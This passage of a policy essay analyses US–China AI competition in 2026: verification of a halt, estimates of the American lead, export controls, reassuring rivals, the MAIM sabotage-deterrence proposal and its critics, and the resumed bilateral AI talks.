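Inspectors can reduce the risk of theft by limiting how much information leaves their equipment. At one kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years. But a few pages describing a new training method would take only a couple of minutes, so the limit would not protect the method. Automated inspection by AI could help by reporting only whether the code breaks a rule, although each side would have to trust the AI system. Military systems would be even harder to inspect,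 because governments would want to exempt them and a cheater would want to use the exemption to conceal violations.

The United States may also object to inspection. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the AI Futures Project's less cooperative scenarios, negotiations fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. That is a guess about a future government, but it fits the American reluctance about treaties that Chatham House describes.

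Plan A would publish frontier research, which would leave inspectors fewer secrets to steal and let each government see more of what the other's companies were doing. But a follower would also have more to copy. In Gan's model, halving the speed at which knowledge spreads lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and faster spreading shortens it. Publication would therefore make a breakout easier to notice but leave less time to respond.

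## Winning and keeping a national lead

A government that doesn't trust inspectors to catch cheating may prefer to stay ahead of its rivals and rely on its own caution. The usual candidate is the United States. For this to work, a country must get ahead, stay ahead, and get other states to accept the outcome. It must also slow down to use part of its lead on safety, since otherwise it is only racing. If it loses its lead by slowing down, a less careful developer may decide what happens.

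In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei agreed with opponents of regulation that if the United States slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. He proposed using export controls to create a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He added that the approach might be futile.

### The size of the American lead

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the United States has clearly taken the lead. The size of that lead is harder to establish. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters the United States was leading "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

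Most published estimates are smaller. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how many months Chinese models trail American ones. Its figures for 2026 instead compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open-weight and closed models only on cybersecurity skills, using GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

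Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware reports the estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and notes that Mozilla advocates open models. The largest published figure for the gap, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is a projection for late 2026 that assumes Chinese developers will find American models harder to copy.

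| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Closed and open-weight models, up to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Closed and open-weight models, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
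| Tom's Hardware | Western and Chinese models, projection | Up to 9 months |
| Trump, in CBS News | The United States and China | 12 to 18 months |

Trump's figure is well above the averages, but some experts have given ranges that include it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a Chinese company takes six to 18 months to match the best new American model. PolitiFact's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, which quotes Sheehan, also reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the gap at six months.

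Other publications report that the gap has almost disappeared. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), it had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by only 2.7% in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar result from Bloomberg Intelligence. On the LiveBench benchmark, a DeepSeek model released in September scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

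A percentage gap on one test can't be converted into a lead in months, and different tests give different gaps. On a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47, or 28% lower.

The gap is also wider for some dangerous skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed an earlier Moonshot model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a test of turning known software weaknesses into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the general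 index that same month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

By September it had fallen to ninth, because American companies had released newer models. Such swings make it unwise to extrapolate. Mozilla calculated that the length of the tasks open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had held, open models would have overtaken closed ones in about a year, but the newer scores from Artificial Analysis point the other way.

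Most of these estimates suggest a lead of about four to nine months. They mainly compare released models. If American companies are holding back much stronger ones, the true lead is larger, unless Chinese companies are doing the same.

### How rivals catch up

The leader's own work helps its followers. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's release of o1 also shifted competition toward algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate rather than follow. Before o1, much of the American lead had rested on chips and capital.

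Followers can also learn from a finished product through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. They also cite Anthropic's report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its models. According to The Korea Times, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

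A company can make distillation harder, for instance by hiding a model's reasoning from users. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that such measures are hindering DeepSeek. But a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers, so it can't prevent distillation completely.

Open-weight models give everyone a better starting point. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. The best open-weight models still need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so releasing it helps governments and companies more than individuals. The release also spreads Chinese technology. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used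 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI, were open-weight and built in China.

Espionage might matter more if the two countries raced harder. Arbel and Tokson think that AI models in companies' data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in classified facilities, and that haste would make security worse.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argues that some of China's other advantages matter less than people in Washington assume. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Stories about Chinese researchers returning home are also misleading, because 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in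 2025. Qian concludes that neither electricity nor returning researchers would matter much in the time a slowdown might last.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for chip sales to most of the world but was never enforced. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), the rule exempted certain allies and small orders, and Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided".

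The Trump administration then legalised some chip sales to China. In July 2025 it let Nvidia sell China a less advanced chip, and in January 2026 it allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful type. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips.

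Chinese companies could still rent computing hardware that export controls stopped them from buying. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible breaches of the controls. A member of Congress had warned that the controls covered physical exports but not remote access, which gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them.

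On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains its main provisions. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. They also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A data centre that already has the chips must get permission if it starts renting out that much power to a Chinese company.

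The rule also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. The new rule therefore tightens controls on chips but loosens controls on the models American companies make with them.

The limit on renting equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At full speed, 750 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. In 90 days they could do the 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. They would need about 21 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, an American model from July 2025. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at full speed. Under the limit, Chinese companies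 can therefore still train models like their recent ones on rented chips, but they can't match the largest American training runs. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company could also try to rent from several unconnected data centres.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. It is therefore too early to measure the rule's effect, but there are some signs of tighter supply. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that data centres in Asia had computing power they could not rent out. Chinese chips are a poor substitute. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, whereas Nvidia's Rubin performs up to 50 quadrillion when running models.

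There is also evidence that the controls have achieved less than their supporters hoped. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in Mint, thinks Chinese companies' skill at getting good results from the hardware they have could weaken the restrictions. Nobody can observe how far China would have advanced without the controls, but they have probably slowed Chinese developers without producing anything like the two-year margin in Amodei's example.

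The controls could also backfire by pushing China to stop ordering American chips and learn to make good ones. The United States would then lose its influence over what China can train. Both draft agreements for a halt would also be weaker, because they depend on a chip supply that a few companies control.

### Spending the lead

Amodei wrote in September 2026, in a passage that Qian quotes, that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead". If a follower keeps advancing at normal speed, a leader that is seven months ahead can stop for seven months before its rival draws level. It can also work at half speed for 14 months, or at three-quarters speed for 28. Each option uses up the whole lead and leaves the leader seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

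A real follower would probably take longer, because it would have less to copy. The estimates from ChinaTalk and Gan both suggest a limit of about a year. But a leader that used the full year would have no lead left, so a careful one would have to start again earlier.

Amodei's example spends a quarter of the lead on safety. That is about seven weeks of a seven-month lead, and only three to four and a half months even on Trump's figure. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei said that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The measured American lead can't provide that much time by itself, which helps explain why he now also wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and their governments to seek coordination with China.

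The United States government has not promised to use any of its lead to slow down. In September 2026 Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Two weeks earlier, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins", as Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports. Trump believes the lead is 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the published estimates, so he isn't refusing because he thinks it is too short.

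Companies have gone further, but they have not promised to stop on a given date or at a given level of capability. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This could let evaluators check whether a company is keeping its promises, which is necessary before anyone can rely on a voluntary slowdown.

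In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a real commitment, since it names a condition for stopping. But Anthropic would judge whether the condition had been met, and Amodei gives no test that an outsider could apply. The essay also proposes laws that would limit the speed of AI progress. These would be more reliable because they would not depend on one company's judgement.

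Anthropic's commercial position makes Dario Amodei's call for a slower AI race harder to trust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he made it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position, but it can lose its lead if it slows down alone. Both are reasons for governments to set the rules.

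### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it felt comfortable slowing down. Nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. Chinese models have lagged behind American ones in every comparison on Epoch AI's index, yet commentators keep reporting that China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes this to anxiety about losing, which makes people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements. If Qian is right, the United States would not pause even with a wider lead, because it would always find another reason to wait.

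Some people also benefit from this anxiety. Arbel and Tokson describe how opponents of regulation used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. A technology lobbyist said that separate state rules would "only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Arbel and Tokson think the race gives laboratories that neglect safety a "convenient alibi".

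China's stated goals give some support to the claim that there is no real race. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in fields such as manufacturing, health care and education, and are not trying to achieve AGI. If the US government raced towards superintelligence because it assumed China was doing the same, it could prompt China to start racing.

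Anthropic argues that the countries where companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and that democratic governments should have this responsibility. It also points out that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their power. AI that could do this work would remove that limit.

Anthropic profits from the view that American companies should stay in front, but that doesn't make the view wrong. Chan himself says that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and several Chinese companies are trying to match the best American models. The competition is real, even if it has no end point. But Arbel and Tokson show that it doesn't justify every measure people defend in its name. They accept that an American lead is worth having, and recommend protecting it through chips, data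 centres and electricity while applying the same safety regulation to AI as to other industries.

### Getting rivals to accept a leader

Even a cautious leader might frighten other states into attacking it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure them. They use "trampling" for the case in which a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but a government that expected to be trampled might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. (Rivals might also try sabotage, which is less drastic.)

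Patell and Guest define restraint as deciding not to threaten a rival's survival even after gaining the power to do so. Rivals would have to believe in this restraint before the power existed. A government can make a promise more believable by setting up consequences for itself if it breaks the promise, which international relations scholars call "tying hands". For example, it could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation.

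A promise not to coerce rivals is credible only if the United States would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Suppose the loss of reputation is worth 5. If the United States could gain only 3 by coercing a rival today, the rival can believe the promise. If powerful AI raises the gain to 100, the rival can't, because a government that intended to break the promise would also make it, then wait until it had the AI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Reputation may also matter less once the United States has powerful AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to retaliate.

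They call the other main difficulty the type shift problem. Governments change, and so do the people in them. Suppose a rival is 95% sure that the present American government would not trample it, and thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a restrained government will become aggressive. After ten years, its confidence falls to 57%, even if nobody has done anything threatening. The rival may also suspect that so much power would make a government more aggressive.

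Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival is difficult if it is certain the United States will gain such an advantage, but easier if it is not. Suppose the rival's loss would be 100 if it were trampled and 30 if it fought a preventive war that stopped the American project. If the rival is certain the United States will gain the advantage, it does better to attack if it thinks the chance of then being trampled is above 30%. If it thinks the United States has only a 40% chance of gaining the advantage, it does better to attack only if it thinks the chance of then being trampled is above 75%. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why American promises would not have to be perfectly credible.

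Patell and Guest suggest several measures that would not need technical breakthroughs, including diplomacy, rules about who can use powerful systems inside the government, and writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to trample anyone. Some of the mechanisms that might be most reassuring to rivals depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

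Patell and Guest respond to the objection that the United States would be making concessions to its adversaries. They argue that it would be acting in its own interest, because a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war against the Soviet Union.

Private companies can also frighten rival governments. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. American companies' talk of superintelligence may therefore alarm Beijing even if the US government has no part in it.

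Official American statements have mostly suggested little interest in restraint. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, aims for "global dominance" in AI. Amodei's proposal to slow down while staying ahead did not reassure China either. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in major military operations, but Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition. It also doesn't limit what a leading country could do with its advantage, as long as a person gives the order.

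Widening the lead makes reassurance harder. In the example above, suppose tighter export controls raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, from 40% to 60%. The rival would then do better to attack if it put the chance of trampling above 50%, whereas before the threshold was 75%. The same controls would give American developers more time to work on safety, so a government that follows this strategy has a reason to widen its lead, but it has to offer more reassurance as it does.

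## Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

A state that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to disable it before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it.

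Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. If every state expects this, none tries. Rivals fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that rivals could not rely on that state's promise not to use the advantage. Rivals would also have a reason to act if they expected the developer to lose control of its AI, since that would endanger them too. A state threatened with sabotage would prefer to slow down rather than lose the project or risk a war.

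Under the proposal, sabotage could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. States would climb this "escalation ladder" one step at a time, giving both sides chances to stop and negotiate.

### Whether states already live under it

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. Hendrycks and his co-authors made a weaker claim in their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*: "we expect it will become the default regime".

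The evidence for the stronger claim is mostly about what states could do. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. As precedents for sabotage, Barnett and Scher list American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But none of those targets could have answered with a large nuclear strike, as the United States and China both could.

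A capability deters only if the other side expects it to be used, and there is little sign that the United States or China expects this. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr finds that neither government seems to be thinking this way. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 also suggests that he didn't expect China to sabotage American projects, since that would have given him reason to be more careful.

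During Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reports that people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis or check their bank balances the next morning. Iran said it was targeting the centres' support for its enemies' military and intelligence work, so the strikes show that data centres have become targets in war, but not that a state would start a war to stop an AI project.

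Then in September the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's lead author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes called missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* responded that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism", and described the report as part of an American effort to contain China. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and its opinion may not be the government's. But MAIM requires each side to see the other's threats as a rule that binds both, and the editorial described the American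 proposals only as hostile.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and find it weaker or more doubtful on all of them. The main differences are:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable an AI project |
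| What triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, which can develop gradually |
| Whether others can see the trigger | Yes, in time to respond | Partly: large data centres are visible, but better methods may not be |
| Whether a strike would succeed | Almost certainly | Uncertain, and less likely as defences improve |
| Whether the damage lasts | Yes | Perhaps only until the state rebuilds or moves the work |

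MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and each side keeps enough protected weapons to do so. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, and that MAIM requires the opposite, since it depends on first strikes being possible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid. They argue that MAIM prevents a danger rather than punishing an attack, so it needs no protected second strike. The victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of losing it can deter either way. Hendrycks and Khoja also ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, and want it to last only some years, until states can build an arrangement they can verify.

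This answers the objection about identifying the attacker. The other differences still matter, and some matter more for prevention than for retaliation. For example, a government that sees missiles coming knows it is under attack, while one considering sabotage of an AI project has to act on a forecast of the danger.

Another problem is that carrying out the threat may leave its target little worse off than complying would. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state that stops its own project loses much the same thing as one whose rivals destroy it. In the worked example of two racing states, with C, the loss in a catastrophe, set at 10, a state expects 6 if it races alone and 4 if both pause. Suppose successful sabotage simply returns both states to a mutual pause. If it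 works half the time, racing is worth 5 on average, and it remains better than pausing unless sabotage is certain to work.

If sabotage also reduces the racing state's payoff by another 2 through wrecked equipment and lost time, racing is worth only 4 when sabotage has a 50% chance of success, and any higher chance deters the state. The threatened sabotage therefore has to either do more than cancel the project or be almost sure to work. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state that nothing could deter. They argue that such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings.

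### Knowing when to act

A threat needs a red line, an action that will provoke a response. The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. This is a sensible choice because such a recursion might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. But states could reach it gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that the early stages are arguably already visible in coding agents' work for AI companies. Wildeford and Delaney expect a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

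Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. States could also clarify their limits through talks, or through small acts of sabotage as warnings. But everyone would recognise an attack on the power grid once it happened, even if they disagreed about how bad it had to be to cross the line, whereas an AI company could automate the last tenth of its research without anyone outside noticing.

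The critics also doubt that rivals would have enough time to act. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that more transparency would let states set earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so there are no observations to settle the disagreement.

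A government can also misjudge a rival's AI progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government notices China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, concludes that China is racing ahead, and orders sabotage. A government watching chips and data centres could also make the opposite error and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

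In the earlier example, a state that would lose 100 if a rival trampled it, and 30 in a preventive war, did better to attack once it put the chance of being trampled above 30%. If its estimates were accurate, seven in ten attacks made at that threshold would be on a rival that was never going to trample it. If a cyberattack worked as well and the state lost only 5 by launching it, the threshold would fall to 5%, and 19 in 20 attacks made there would be mistakes. Milder sabotage therefore reduces the harm from each mistake but leads to more mistakes.

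Each government would know that the other was making the same calculation. A state that expected an attack might strike first, which Arnold calls a "preemptive spiral". Rehman and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's warnings and talks would reduce the danger.

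They are right that the fear would exist anyway. But a government that announces a policy of sabotage also prepares to carry it out, and its rival can see this. The policy would therefore make things safer only if the talks and transparency kept up with the preparations for attack, and hostile governments find it easier to prepare attacks than to arrange transparency.

### From sabotage to war

The threat also has to be believable. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think the target country could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and Chinese leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war.

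Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, but they don't rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because a crisis there would already involve the source of most advanced chips.

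Cyberattacks are the most credible threat, since states already use them against each other, but they may not stop a determined project. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would have lost the milder options that still allowed them to back down.

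Oscar Delaney, an early critic of MAIM, later estimated the probability of each step in its argument. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney thinks it 60% likely that China would disrupt American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If China did so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM accurately describes what states will do.

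Delaney's figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down. This outcome need not be a war, but it is where a war would be most likely to start. The figures are one researcher's judgements. Raising each of the probabilities behind the 25% chance of success by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten points gives 15%. Delaney doesn't treat success as far-fetched, but estimates that it is not much more likely than the dangerous outcome.

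### Staying open to attack

MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and to avoid protecting the data centres so heavily that rivals feel threatened. Barnett and Scher compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences because they could undermine nuclear deterrence.

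In Barnett and Scher's version of the scenario, "threat of sabotage", security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for a rival government to watch the project and interfere with it. Rivals must also be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within the breakout time. Barnett and Scher wonder whether repeated sabotage would keep working, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim how to defend against it.

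An American government would find it hard to defend a policy of leaving its most valuable companies open to Chinese attack. RAND researchers have instead recommended making the AI industry harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, promise not to attack China's, and avoid falling behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, together with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier proposal to deter attacks on AI infrastructure by threatening retaliation.

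The two approaches start from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment gives one country absolute control. If so, sabotage would start a war to prevent something that was not going to happen. If instead a recursion can open a large gap between countries within months, resilient data centres would protect the leader's project just when rivals most wanted to stop it. There is little direct evidence for either forecast.

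### Whether rivalry could close the option

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the "more minimal" versions of MAIM require no new treaty, because each state can spy on its rivals and prepare to disrupt their AI projects on its own. Rivalry therefore can't close this option by making governments refuse to sign, as it can with a halt, and distrust is part of what makes the threat work.

But rivalry could close this option physically, even if no one rejected it. If competition led states to bury their data centres, spread training over many sites or keep their best systems secret, the threat would lose its force. Better algorithms would have a similar effect by reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Someone replying on the paper's behalf under Wildeford and Delaney's post accepted that this could happen, and suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralised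 and visible. Barnett and Scher likewise think that early agreements against secrecy may be essential. Keeping MAIM stable therefore requires some of the cooperation that it was meant to do without.

For now the option is open in a crude form, because large training runs still depend on big data centres and both countries could damage some of them. A stable version doesn't exist yet, because it needs shared red lines and an accepted ladder of responses.

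### A step towards a halt

Hendrycks and Khoja call escalation ladders, transparency and verification the "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. States that rely on threats have strong reason to want better information about each other, and the same information would let inspectors check that a halt was being observed. Delaney adds that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown.

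MAIM could also help enforce an agreement. If a full race would be so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to rejoin it, as in one of Gan's cases, governments could threaten sabotage instead, which doesn't require building dangerous AI. Plan A's "mutually assured compute destruction" relies on this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, similarly wrote in 2023 that the parties to a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In both cases the threat backs an agreement that specifies in advance what is forbidden, whereas MAIM without an agreement leaves each government to decide that for itself.

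Barnett and Scher describe how this kind of deterrence might turn into something much like the off switch they prefer. States could first allow more monitoring, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. They could then lengthen breakout times by dismantling some data centres and chip factories.

Deterrence could also make a halt less likely. Arnold points out that the spying MAIM depends on can help a follower steal the leader's methods. A government that fears sabotage also has reason to hide its work before any inspector arrives. MAIM is aimed at bids for dominance, but Barnett and Scher warn that if the two countries stopped fearing each other's AI, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

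## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Neither a negotiated halt nor stable deterrence is possible unless the American and Chinese governments discuss AI. They resumed those discussions in 2026, after a gap of more than two years, and their presidents met three times between May and November. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Nothing they have announced would slow AI development.

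### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, wrote that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. But no second meeting followed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the long silence "remarkable", given how fast the technology was moving. Both writers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

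Biden and Xi agreed on one rule in that period, affirming in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, treats this as the forerunner of what Trump and Xi discussed two years later. The rule probably required neither side to give up much, and it did not cover any other military use of AI.

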